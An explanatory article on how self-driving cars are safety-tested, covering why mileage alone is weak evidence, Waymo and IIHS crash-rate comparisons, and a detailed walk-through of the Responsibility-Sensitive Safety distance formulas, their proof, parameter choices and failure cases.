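# Testing self-driving cars: formal safety rules, falsification and driving scenarios

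## What is tested in a self-driving car, and why driving miles are not enough

In a self-driving car, hardware and software do the work of the driver. Cameras and other sensors record the surroundings, computers choose a course of action, and motors turn the wheels and apply the brakes. Engineers call this hardware and software an automated driving system. The robotaxis that now carry passengers in several American cities drive without human supervision, but only within their operational design domain, meaning the roads and weather their developers have chosen. Before such a car goes out with nobody at the wheel, and again whenever its software changes, somebody has to judge whether it is safe enough, and testing supplies much of the evidence. It is not obvious what to test or how to tell a pass from a fail.

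### From camera to brakes

The traditional design splits driving into three stages: sense, plan and act. Suppose the vehicle under test, which testers call the ego vehicle, is travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph) towards a stationary car in its lane. The sensing stage turns camera images, and often radar and laser measurements, into a list of objects, which here contains one stationary car 60 metres ahead. The planning stage chooses a response, such as stopping behind the car or changing lanes. The acting stage turns that choice into brake pressure and wheel angle. If the ego vehicle brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs three seconds and 22.5 metres to stop, so the first two stages must finish before the gap shrinks to 22.5 metres.

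An end-to-end system has no such stages. A single neural network maps the sensor input directly to a driving action, in the simplest case a camera image to a steering angle. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to example data rather than from rules that somebody wrote. For *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 practitioners and researchers. They had to ask different questions about the two designs, because asking whether people test single modules or the full system only made sense for the modular one.

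In a modular system, a tester can inspect the list of detected objects that the sensing stage passes to the planning stage, and check whether the stopped car is on it at the right distance. A network that outputs only steering produces no such list, just a steering angle such as "two degrees left". It also can't stop for the car, because something else controls the speed.

### Specifications, oracles and loops

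Every test needs a statement of what should happen. For the stopped car, it might be "the gap never falls below 2 metres". A precise statement of this kind is called a specification, and whatever decides whether a run meets it is called the test oracle.

Some oracles are trivial. A simulator holds the exact position of both vehicles, so a few lines of code can compute the gap at every instant. Others cost money, because someone has to mark the cars in photographs before a network that detects them can be scored. For a steering network there may be no single right answer, because one competent driver would pass the stopped car with two degrees of steering and another with three. Much of the ingenuity in testing neural networks goes into finding oracles for unlabelled data.

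Testers also have to choose how much of the vehicle to test. A component test examines one part on its own, such as the detector, while a whole-vehicle test examines what the car does. Their results can differ. If the detector misses the stopped car in a single image at 60 metres, it fails its component test. But the ego vehicle still has about 35 metres in which to detect the car and begin braking, and it may stop with room to spare. Conversely, a vehicle whose detector scores perfectly can still hit the stopped car if its planner brakes too late.

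Tests also differ in whether the system's output changes its next input. In an open-loop test, it does not. A tester plays back a recording of a human driver approaching the stopped car and braking at 40 metres, and notes what the system would have done at each moment. If the system would have braked too late, the next frame still shows the view from a car that braked in time, so the consequences never appear. In a closed-loop test, on a track or in a simulator, late braking brings the stopped car closer in the next image, and the error can grow or the system can recover from it.

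Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, draw the line between sensing and planning here. They hold that developers can validate sensing offline, against large labelled data sets. Planning is different, because other drivers react to what the car does, and a recording of their reactions to some other car is the wrong evidence. (They concede in a footnote that the car's actions also change what its cameras record, and expect artificially varied data to take care of that.)

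### Broken parts and bad decisions

If the ego vehicle hits the stopped car, the cause may be a brake controller that lost power or a programming error that froze the planner. Engineers treat both as functional safety problems, which the car industry's ISO 26262 standard covers. The standard defines Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, which set targets for hardware failure rates, and prescribes how developers specify, trace and test their software.

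A self-driving car can crash even when every chip and line of code works as intended. Its planner might brake too late, for example, because its rules assume that a stopped car will soon move off. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the term "nominal safety" for whether a vehicle makes safe decisions, assuming that its hardware and software run without error. They point out that a vehicle can meet every functional requirement and still crash, and in 2017 they knew of no standard for the safety of its decisions.

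A neural network that fails to detect the stopped car does not fit this scheme well, because its fitted weights produce a wrong output for this image even though no part has broken and no line of code is wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle such errors separately from planning, mainly through redundancy, with at least two independent subsystems able to detect any object.

### How many miles would be enough

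Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that letting a car drive and counting its crashes cannot test its decisions for the events that matter most. Their argument rests mainly on a short calculation.

Suppose a self-driving car crashes with probability p in each hour of driving, independently of the other hours. The chance that it drives m hours without a crash is (1 − p)^m. In a test lasting 1/p hours, it would crash once on average, but when p is small, the chance that it doesn't crash at all is about e⁻¹, or 37%. So more than a third of such tests would fail to distinguish this car from one that never crashes.

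Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours, or p = 10⁻⁶. At 30 mph, a test of a million hours covers 30 million miles. They also guess, based on airbags and aviation standards, that society will accept machine drivers only if they are a thousand times safer than people. That lowers p to 10⁻⁹ and lengthens the test to 30 billion miles.

These distances are still too short for the usual standard of proof, which is 95% confidence that the rate of fatal crashes is below p. That requires a run without a fatal crash so long that a system with rate p would complete it only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^m equal to 0.05 gives m of about 3/p, which triples the distances to 90 million and 90 billion miles. Even a car twice as safe as the target may well fail this test, because it would average 1.5 fatal crashes over 3/p hours and would finish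 without any only 22% of the time.

Every figure here scales with the paper's assumed rate of 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour, which can be checked against American road data. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, counts deaths per mile rather than per hour. Its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) gives 1.17 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for 2017 and an estimated 1.10 for 2025. Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports an agency estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. At 30 mph, the 2025 rate is 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, a third of what the paper assumes. The comparison is rough, since one fatal crash can kill several people or involve several vehicles, but it supports the paper's order of magnitude.

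If human drivers cause fewer deaths per mile than the paper assumed, a self-driving car needs even more test miles to show that it is as safe. The 1/p estimate rises to about 91 million miles, and 95% confidence requires 273 million. Showing that the car is a thousand times safer would take 273 billion miles without a death, roughly the distance driven in the whole United States in a month.

Mileage is also weak evidence if the driving is easy. A developer can accumulate miles on empty roads, where the planner never has to respond to other drivers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the same criticism of counting disengagements, when a human safety driver has to take over. Disengagements are more frequent than crashes and so easier to count, but a car that has none in light traffic may still be unsafe in a crowded city, and near misses may be a poor guide to the rare, difficult cases. Simulated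 miles cost little, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that anyone can show a simulator to be realistic enough.

### What 271 million driverless miles show

No company had driven anything like these distances in 2017, but Waymo now has. The company, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same places, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The method comes from a peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The crash counts below are calculated from the crash reductions that Waymo publishes.

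| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes (approx.) | Expected at the human rate (approx.) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | −95% |

This is strong evidence for injuries. Three serious crashes is a small number, but even the top of a 95% interval around three is about nine, far below 58. The gains vary by type of crash, though. Injury crashes at intersections fell by 96%, while front-to-rear injury crashes, which include hitting a stopped vehicle from behind, fell by only 48%, to 88 against an expected 169. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, so the 88 may include robotaxis that braked too late as well as robotaxis that a human driver ran into.

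These figures come from a company assessing its own product, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, analyzed federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives Waymo a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, with 81% fewer injury crashes. The crash rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. The institute could not assess other companies in the same way because none of them publish their driverless mileage.

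Both comparisons use the average human driver, which includes drunk and exhausted drivers. An attentive, sober driver would be harder to beat. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, adds that half of Waymo's crashes in the institute's data happened on streets with limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and slower crashes do less harm. The results also don't carry over to conditions outside the data. Waymo's cities get little snow, and its benchmarks exclude freeways.

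Waymo says that it has not yet driven enough miles to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes, and it publishes no separate rate for them. At the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles. By the 3/p rule, that distance would be just about enough to claim that the cars match the average American driver if nobody had died.

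*Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (Tucson.com, 2026) describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit the rider and drove away. Even if this were the only death on the record, it would not show whether the cars kill more or less often than human drivers do. If three deaths were expected at the human rate, chance alone would produce one or none about 20% of the time. Crash counts also include crashes that a car was involved in but did not cause, whereas the goal that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set is that the car should never *cause* an accident. On this account, the Waymo car did little to cause the crash.

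### When the software changes

A mileage record applies only to the version of the software that drove the miles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that changing even one line of the planning code might introduce a new way to fail, so the count of 30 billion miles has to start again from zero.

If most of a self-driving system stays the same between versions, the miles driven by the old version are surely some evidence about the new one. How much depends on how similar the two versions are, which can't be determined from the miles alone. Waymo pools the miles of all its releases, arguing that splitting them up would weaken the statistics, and notes that recent miles dominate the total. The pooled figures support a claim about the releases taken together, not about any particular one. To assess the safety of a new version, Waymo relies on a separate review before release and on a safety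 case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

The objection is much stronger for deaths than for injuries. In 5 million miles, human drivers would have about 19 injury crashes on Waymo's benchmark, and a release that performs like the fleet so far would have three or four, so the difference shows up quickly. For deaths, a release would have to stay unchanged for more than a year to reach 273 million miles at 5 million a week. In both cases, the evidence comes only after the new software is on the road.

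Four papers from 2017 and 2018 propose ways for a developer to gather evidence sooner than by driving miles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues check the planner's decisions against Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formula for safe distance. Dreossi and colleagues test an emergency-braking system in closed loop, together with the network that detects the car ahead. Pei and colleagues compare the outputs of networks trained for the same task when given the same image. Tian and colleagues test steering networks on road images altered to imitate rain, fog or a tilted camera.

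## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a formula for safe distance

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that a self-driving car should never cause a crash, and should drive carefully enough to make up for other people's reasonable mistakes. They reject the more obvious goal of never being in a crash, because a car in the middle lane of a busy highway can have other cars ahead, behind and on both sides. If the cars on its left and right steer into it at the same moment, its planner cannot prevent a crash. A car that had to avoid this position could not use any highway with more than two lanes.

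This goal requires a definition of what it means to cause an accident. The paper draws on tort law, under which anyone whose actions could hurt others owes them reasonable care. Courts decide what is reasonable case by case. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) replaces that judgement with formulas. Its inventors wanted verdicts that people would agree with, and rules simple enough for engineers to prove that a car obeys them. They also wanted to avoid rules so cautious that the car would hold up traffic, such as one that allowed lane changes only when nobody behind would have to slow down.

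RSS formalizes five common-sense rules:

1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

The fifth rule can override traffic law. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a public summary of the rules, gives the example of an object that suddenly appears in the car's path. The car must then swerve into the next lane, even across a line it may not normally cross, unless that would cause a different collision.

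### The safe following distance

The rule about the car in front is the easiest to turn into a formula. Suppose the ego vehicle follows another car along a single lane. In the worst case that RSS allows for, the front car brakes hard without warning, the ego vehicle speeds up for a moment before it reacts, and then it brakes only moderately. Six quantities describe this case:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car (here the ego vehicle) and the front car.
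- ρ (rho) is the response time, between the moment the danger begins and the moment the rear car brakes.
- a_acc is the greatest acceleration of the rear car during the response time.
- b_min is the least braking that the rear car applies after the response time.
- b_max is the hardest braking that the front car applies.

A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v stops in a distance of v²/(2b). The front car therefore travels v_f²/(2·b_max) before it stops. The ego vehicle first travels v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² during its response time, which it ends at the speed v_r + ρ·a_acc. From that speed it needs another (v_r + ρ·a_acc)²/(2·b_min) to stop. The gap has to make up the difference between the two cars' stopping distances:

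d = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_acc)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max))

This calculation only compares where the two cars come to rest, and they might touch before that. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, rules this out by considering how the two speeds can compare over time. If the ego vehicle is faster throughout, the gap shrinks until the ego vehicle stops. If the front car starts out faster, the gap grows at first. It starts to shrink only if the front car becomes slower than the ego vehicle, and then it keeps shrinking until both have stopped, because the front car brakes harder. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. The argument requires b_min to be smaller than b_max.

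For an illustration, let both cars drive at 30 metres per second (67 mph), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a_acc of 3 m/s² and b_min of 5 m/s². The ego vehicle travels 15.4 metres before it brakes and 99.2 metres while braking, or 114.6 metres in all. The safe gap then depends on how hard the front car might brake:

| Hardest braking by the front car (b_max) | Front car's stopping distance | Safe gap | Cars per hour in one lane |
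|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 56 m | 58 m | 1,700 |
| 10 m/s² | 45 m | 70 m | 1,450 |
| Instant stop | 0 m | 115 m | 900 |

The last column assumes that every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the safe gap. A higher b_max protects the ego vehicle against harder braking by the car in front, but it requires a longer gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the assumption that the front car can stop instantly, because normal traffic could not flow under it, and they want regulators to set the parameter values.

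The formula is also very sensitive to the difference in speed between the two cars. With b_max at 8 m/s², an ego vehicle travelling at 20 m/s behind a car travelling at 30 m/s needs a gap of only 35 centimetres, because the front car needs much more distance to stop. If the speeds are swapped, the ego vehicle needs a gap of 90 metres.

### When a situation becomes dangerous

Cars in neighbouring lanes often drive much less than 58 metres apart, which is harmless as long as they stay in their lanes. RSS therefore also defines a safe sideways distance. In the worst case, both cars accelerate sideways towards each other during the response time and then brake sideways until neither is moving across the road. Even then, a small margin, μ (mu), must remain between them. Since no car holds a perfectly straight line, RSS ignores wobbles within a band of width μ.

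Suppose the sideways acceleration is at most 0.2 m/s², the sideways braking is at least 0.8 m/s² and the margin is 10 centimetres. With the same response time as before, two cars driving straight need 16 centimetres between them. If one moves towards the other at 1 metre per second, they need 1.4 metres.

A situation is dangerous when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways, because they can't collide unless both are true. The danger begins when the second of these distances becomes unsafe. RSS then prescribes a *proper response*, which depends on whether that was the lengthwise or the sideways distance.

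If the lengthwise distance was the last to become unsafe, the rear car may accelerate at up to a_acc during its response time. After that, it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops while the gap is still unsafe, it must stay stopped. The front car must not brake harder than b_max.

If it was the sideways distance, both cars have the response time to react, and then each must brake sideways until it no longer approaches the other. Cars that meet head-on follow a different lengthwise rule. Both must brake to a stop, and the one on the wrong side of the road must brake harder.

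These responses can be rough on passengers, as Hasuo points out. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed them for extreme cases and expect a good planner to keep enough distance that it seldom needs them.

### A cut-in with a 40-metre gap

Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 30 m/s, and another car at the same speed is 40 metres ahead in the lane to its left. The ego vehicle would need 58 metres behind a car in its own lane, so the lengthwise distance is unsafe. The sideways distance is safe, so neither car has to respond.

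Now the other car starts to move right at 1 metre per second. Once the sideways gap is less than 1.4 metres, the situation is dangerous. The sideways distance became unsafe last, so the proper response is also sideways. The other car must stop moving sideways. The ego vehicle is driving straight and only has to avoid steering towards the other car.

The result is different if the other car moved in earlier, when it was 70 metres ahead, and later slowed down until the gap was too short. The sideways distance then became unsafe before the lengthwise distance, so the ego vehicle must brake. If it fails to brake and the gap therefore shrinks to 40 metres, the ego vehicle is at fault, even though the cars' positions at 40 metres would look much the same in both cases. If both distances become unsafe at the same time, the original definition applies both responses, while *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive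 Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) requires only the lengthwise one.

A car that cuts in at 40 metres has broken the rules, but RSS's fifth rule still requires the ego vehicle to evade it if it can. The evasive manoeuvre must avoid a collision, assuming that the other car keeps its present acceleration or, if it is braking, brakes to a stop. The manoeuvre must also end with the danger over, involve no braking harder than b_max, and not break the proper response towards anyone else.

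Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* describes the usual case as moderate braking. In this example, braking at 2 m/s² for 1.3 seconds is enough. The ego vehicle slows to 27.4 m/s, where the safe gap is 41.4 metres, and by then the actual gap has grown to 41.7 metres.

The duty can also require much more. If the other car cuts in and immediately brakes at 8 m/s², it stops with its rear bumper 96 metres ahead of where the ego vehicle was at the cut-in. An ego vehicle that holds its speed for half a second and then brakes at 5 m/s² needs 105 metres to stop, so it hits the car. It shares the responsibility for the crash because braking at 6 m/s² would have stopped it in 90 metres. If the car had cut in only 10 metres ahead, the ego vehicle could not have stopped in time even by braking at 8 m/s². The other driver would then bear the whole responsibility, unless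 the ego vehicle could have steered around the car.

### Why the ego vehicle never hits the car in front

The safe distance and the proper response fit together so that a proof of safety is possible. For a single lane, it assumes that no car reverses and that the front car never brakes harder than b_max. Then it goes as follows:

1. The ego vehicle starts from rest. It may not move off while the gap is unsafe, so the gap is safe when it does.
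2. Take any moment at which the gap is safe and no collision has happened yet. If the gap stays safe for ever, there will be no collision, because cars that touch have no gap at all.
3. Otherwise, at some point the gap becomes unsafe. The ego vehicle begins its proper response at that instant. The formula gives a distance in which it can stop behind the front car by responding in this way, even if the front car brakes at b_max. So it does not hit the front car while it responds.
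4. If the gap becomes safe again during the response, the argument returns to step 2. If the ego vehicle comes to a stop first, it waits until the gap is safe and then moves off, which also leads back to step 2.

This is a proof by induction. Each pass through the steps extends the collision-free period to another safe moment, so the ego vehicle never hits the front car.

Given the proof, a program needs only the two speeds and the current gap to check that the car can still avoid a collision later. It does not have to predict what the front driver will do. The proof needs the assumption about reversing because a car that rolls backwards down a hill can hit a car behind it that did nothing wrong. In that case, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would hold the front car responsible. They wrote their proof by hand. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses RSS as a case study in formal verification, in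 which software checks the steps of such proofs.

### From two cars to all traffic

On a real road, the ego vehicle has many neighbours, and the right response to one might be the wrong response to another. RSS avoids such conflicts because the limits imposed by different neighbours can all be met at once. Suppose the ego vehicle must brake at 5 m/s² or more because of the car ahead, but no harder than 8 m/s² because of the car behind, and must not steer left because of a car on its left. Braking at 6 m/s² and driving straight meets all three limits. If several cars ahead require different amounts of braking, the largest amount is enough for all of them.

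Software can therefore check each neighbour separately. With 20 cars nearby, it makes 20 comparisons instead of working through every combination of what they might do together. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that separate checks would no longer be enough if we added a plausible rule requiring a car to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind. The car might then have to accelerate for the driver behind and brake for the driver ahead at the same time.

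The paper then extends the proof from one lane to a road with several parallel lanes. Before two cars collide, both the lengthwise and sideways distances between them must become unsafe. If both cars respond properly, the distance that became unsafe last never reaches zero. So if everyone on the road follows the rules, nobody crashes, which the paper calls "utopia".

Nobody expects human drivers to always respond properly, so the result is mainly a check on the rules themselves. If two cars could both respond properly and still collide, the rules couldn't be used to decide who was at fault. For an RSS car among human drivers, the rules guarantee only that it won't be responsible for a crash. Even this guarantee assumes that the car knows the true positions and speeds of the vehicles around it.

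### Junctions and hidden road users

At a junction the two roads have no common direction, so RSS replaces "in front" and "behind" with the distance to the point where the routes cross, and gives one route priority over the other. A car on a side road normally has to be able to stop before it enters the main road. If it has already pulled out, drivers on the main road who have room to stop must do so even though they have priority, because RSS treats priority as "given, not taken". The same applies to a car stuck in the middle of a junction after its light has turned red.

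Mobileye admits that the result can look odd. Under RSS, a driver on the main road who had room to stop and didn't may bear all the responsibility, while most people would also put some of the blame on the driver who pulled out. The company answers that the rules will never clear its own car where people would blame it. That is true when its car has priority, but when its car pulls out, the same rule clears it of a crash for which people might well hold it partly to blame.

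RSS needs further assumptions about road users the car can't see. A child may be standing behind any parked car, and Mobileye calculates that a car prepared for the worst case would have to pass a row of parked cars at less than 1 metre per second, even from 5 metres away. People don't drive that slowly, so RSS lets the car assume that hidden road users stay below a reasonable speed, which depends on the place.

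Mobileye adds a test for crashes with a pedestrian who was hidden at first. The car is not responsible if it was driving at a reasonable speed, did not accelerate once the pedestrian was visible, braked until it stopped or hit the pedestrian, and was slower on average than the pedestrian over that time. The last condition is strict. A car that was doing 30 km/h when a child appeared, and then braked steadily, averages at least 15 km/h until it stops or hits the child, so it is responsible if it hits a child running at 10 km/h.

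RSS also lets the car assume that the drivers it can see are responding properly to things it can't see. This can lead to a crash for which neither party is responsible. Suppose the ego vehicle follows another car at 30 m/s with a gap of 60 metres, slightly more than it needs. The car in front hides a stopped car farther along the lane, then swerves around it at the last moment, leaving the ego vehicle about 60 metres from the stopped car. Even if the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² after half a second, it needs 71 metres to stop, so it will hit the stopped car if the next lane is occupied.

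The ego vehicle kept a safe distance from the only car it could see, and it was entitled to assume that the driver ahead was keeping a safe distance from whatever was in front. To be ready for such a case, every car on a highway would have to leave a gap as long as its full braking distance. The stopped car did nothing, and the driver who swerved broke the rules but was not in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think it unclear whether that driver can be held responsible. They prove that the crash can't happen if all drivers follow the rules, including those about hidden road users, because the driver in front would then have braked in time.

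### Judging a test by the response

These definitions can serve as a test oracle. A program takes the recording of a test run, computes the safe distances at every instant, finds the moments when a situation became dangerous, and checks whether the ego vehicle responded properly. In Hasuo's formulation, a run passes if, at every moment, either the distance is safe or the ego vehicle is carrying out a proper response that it began while the distance was still safe. The actual distance minus the safe distance can also serve as a score, which takes speed into account, unlike the actual distance alone.

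A car can pass a test run that ends in a crash. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) simulated a car approaching a crosswalk. They trained a search program to produce collisions by controlling a pedestrian's movements and the noise in the car's sensors. In one run the car braked hard and responded properly at every step, but the pedestrian still walked into its front corner. When the program searched for any collision, the car was not at fault in most of those it found, so a developer can learn little from them.

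Corso and colleagues then counted a collision as a success for the search only if the car had responded improperly beforehand. In most of the collisions the search now found, the car had behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the run. In one, sensor noise kept the car from stopping at all for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it. The new goal guaranteed that every collision would involve some improper driving, but the experiment shows that such collisions existed and that the original search had mostly missed them. The rules were stricter here than they would be for a real car, because the simulated car had no delay and so its response time was zero.

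The reverse also happens, when the ego vehicle responds improperly and gets away with it. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos (2020), in *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules*, wrote the RSS rules in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. They simulated 1,000 random runs of ten seconds each, in which the ego vehicle shared a three-lane highway with two other cars. They judged every run by RSS and also by a simple rule that the cars keep a fixed minimum distance:

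| | Kept the fixed distance | Broke the fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Followed RSS | 387 | 384 |
| Broke RSS | 19 | 210 |

Hekmatnejad and colleagues regard the 384 runs in which the ego vehicle broke only the distance rule as useless for testing. They regard the 19 runs in which it broke only RSS as dangerous driving that the distance rule missed. The RSS check also shows why a run failed. In 135 of the 229 runs that broke RSS, the ego vehicle's worst violation was accelerating too hard sideways or failing to stop its sideways movement.

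The split between the two rules is less informative than it looks because Hekmatnejad and colleagues chose their parameters for demonstration. They set the front car's hardest braking at 2.5 m/s², below the 4 m/s² they required of the car behind, although the safety proof assumes the opposite. With their values, the formula gives a safe gap of zero when both cars drive at 25 m/s, so some of the 384 runs they would discard may contain tailgating.

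They also had an optimizer search for runs that break the RSS rules, and 58 of its 350 runs (17%) did, compared with 23% of the random runs. When the optimizer searched for violations of the distance rule instead, 594 of its 1,000 runs also broke the RSS rules. In this experiment, at least, RSS was more useful for sorting runs than for finding them.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, assigns fault more simply, based on the two vehicles at the moment of contact. The ego vehicle is not at fault if it was standing still. It is at fault if it drove into a stationary car or a car ahead of it, or if it made any contact with a pedestrian. This method needs no braking parameters and very little computation, but it ignores what happened before the contact. For example, if a car cuts in 10 metres ahead and brakes hard, an ego vehicle that hits it is at fault under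 this method, but would not be at fault under RSS if it had no way to evade.

*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) takes a third approach. It replays a simulated crash with the offending car on the same path and a model of a competent driver controlling the other car's speed, to see whether such a driver would have avoided the crash. RSS is only an extra check. The main driver model brakes harder when the risk is higher, as people do, while RSS switches abruptly between safe and unsafe. With the values used above, RSS requires no action at a gap of 58.4 metres, but at 58.3 metres the ego vehicle has half a second before it must brake at 5 m/s².

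## What the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety guarantee depends on

The guarantee that an RSS car won't cause a crash depends on several assumptions, any of which can be false on a real road. Other road users must stay within the limits the rules set for them. For example, the car in front must never brake harder than b_max. The ego vehicle must start braking within the response time ρ and then decelerate at b_min or more. It must also know other road users' positions, speeds and possible routes.

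### What happens when an assumption is false

Take the earlier example of two cars at 30 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of up to 3 m/s² during that time, b_min of 5 m/s² and b_max of 8 m/s². The safe gap is 58.4 metres. Suppose the ego vehicle keeps exactly this gap, the front car brakes to a stop, and the ego vehicle does no better than the rules require. If all the assumptions hold, it stops just short of the front car. If one is false, it hits the front car at the following speed:

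| False assumption | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| The true gap is 10 metres shorter than the measured one | 10 m/s (22 mph) |
| The front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 11 m/s (24 mph) |
| The ego vehicle manages only 4 m/s² | 14 m/s (32 mph) |
| The ego vehicle takes 1 second to respond | 16 m/s (36 mph) |
| The front car stops instantly | 24 m/s (53 mph) |

A real car might do better by braking harder than b_min. If the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², it avoids the crash when it has misjudged the gap, when it responds late and when the front car brakes too hard. If the front car stops instantly, the ego vehicle still crashes into it, at 17 m/s.

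Hasuo's example of an instant stop is a comet hitting the car in front. A more likely cause is the front car hitting a stationary truck. The ego vehicle isn't held responsible in either case, so the guarantee about blame still holds, even though the passengers may die.

The assumed limits on how pedestrians move are more doubtful. In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a pedestrian standing on a residential street is assumed to accelerate at no more than 2 m/s² for half a second and then slow down at the same rate, covering at most 50 centimetres. The car only has to be able to stay outside a circle of that radius around the pedestrian. But a child who runs after a ball doesn't start slowing down after half a second. At the same acceleration, the child is a metre into the road after one second and four metres after two.

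Routes determine who has priority and where two paths cross. If the ego vehicle can't tell which way another car will go, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require it to obey the limits for every possible route. This preserves the guarantee but delays the ego vehicle. For example, when it is waiting to leave a side road, it has to treat an approaching car as if it will drive straight on, even if that car is signalling a turn. If a developer lets the planner rely on the indicator, the ego vehicle drives more smoothly, but the guarantee fails whenever the other driver has forgotten to turn the indicator off.

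### Choosing the parameters

More cautious parameters make some of these failures rarer but require a longer safe gap. The table compares the example with three alternatives, again with both cars at 30 m/s. The last row uses values that Hasuo quotes from the literature.

| Parameters | Safe gap | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 58 m | 1,700 |
| Response time of 1 second | 84 m | 1,200 |
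| b_min of 7 m/s² | 30 m | 3,100 |
| Response time 0.3 s, acceleration 2 m/s², b_min 4 m/s², b_max 8 m/s² | 70 m | 1,450 |

The ego vehicle's braking makes the largest difference. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect robotic cars to respond faster and brake harder than people, and would let those cars use different values. But a car that follows at 30 metres because it can brake at 7 m/s² must brake that hard whenever the proper response requires it, which is unpleasant for its passengers and impossible on some wet roads.

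Human drivers often follow more closely than most of these values allow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that highway drivers travelling at 30 m/s commonly keep a gap of much less than 45 metres. An RSS car that keeps 58 metres leaves room for other cars to move in, and has to drop back each time one does.

A developer could reduce the safe gap to 40 metres by assuming that the front car never brakes harder than 6 m/s². If that car then brakes at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle may hit it at 14 m/s. The proof is valid whether b_max, the assumed limit on the front car's braking, is 6 or 8 m/s², so it can't be used to choose between them. That choice requires evidence about how hard drivers brake and a decision about how much risk to accept.

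### Slopes and slippery roads

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) criticized RSS for its treatment of slopes, friction and uncertain braking. The safe-distance formula has no term for road surface or gradient. It takes the braking rates b_min and b_max as given, although both depend on where the cars are. The criticism came partly from someone involved in RSS, as the original paper thanks Jack Weast for helping to write up one of its revisions.

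On a level road, a car can brake at no more than about 9.8 m/s² times the coefficient of friction between its tyres and the road. If the coefficient is 0.5, the limit is 4.9 m/s². A 6% downhill slope reduces this by 0.6 to 4.3 m/s², well below the b_min of 5 m/s² in the example. On ice with a coefficient of 0.1, a car on a 10% downhill slope can't stop at all, so no gap is long enough.

The original paper partly addresses this by allowing different parameters for wet, icy or snowy roads. Suppose rain reduces the braking of both cars by a fifth, so that b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 6.4 m/s². The safe gap then grows from 58 to 69 metres, and a car that keeps the old gap may hit the front car at 9 m/s, even though the front car also takes longer to stop. Changing the parameters therefore helps only if the ego vehicle detects that the road is slippery before it has to brake.

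Friction can also differ between the two cars. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² on dry asphalt while the ego vehicle can brake at only 1 m/s² on a patch of ice, the safe gap is 455 metres at 30 m/s and 65 metres at 10 m/s. A planner that always allowed for such a patch would have to drive very slowly all winter, so in practice the developer has to decide which patches of ice are too unlikely to plan for.

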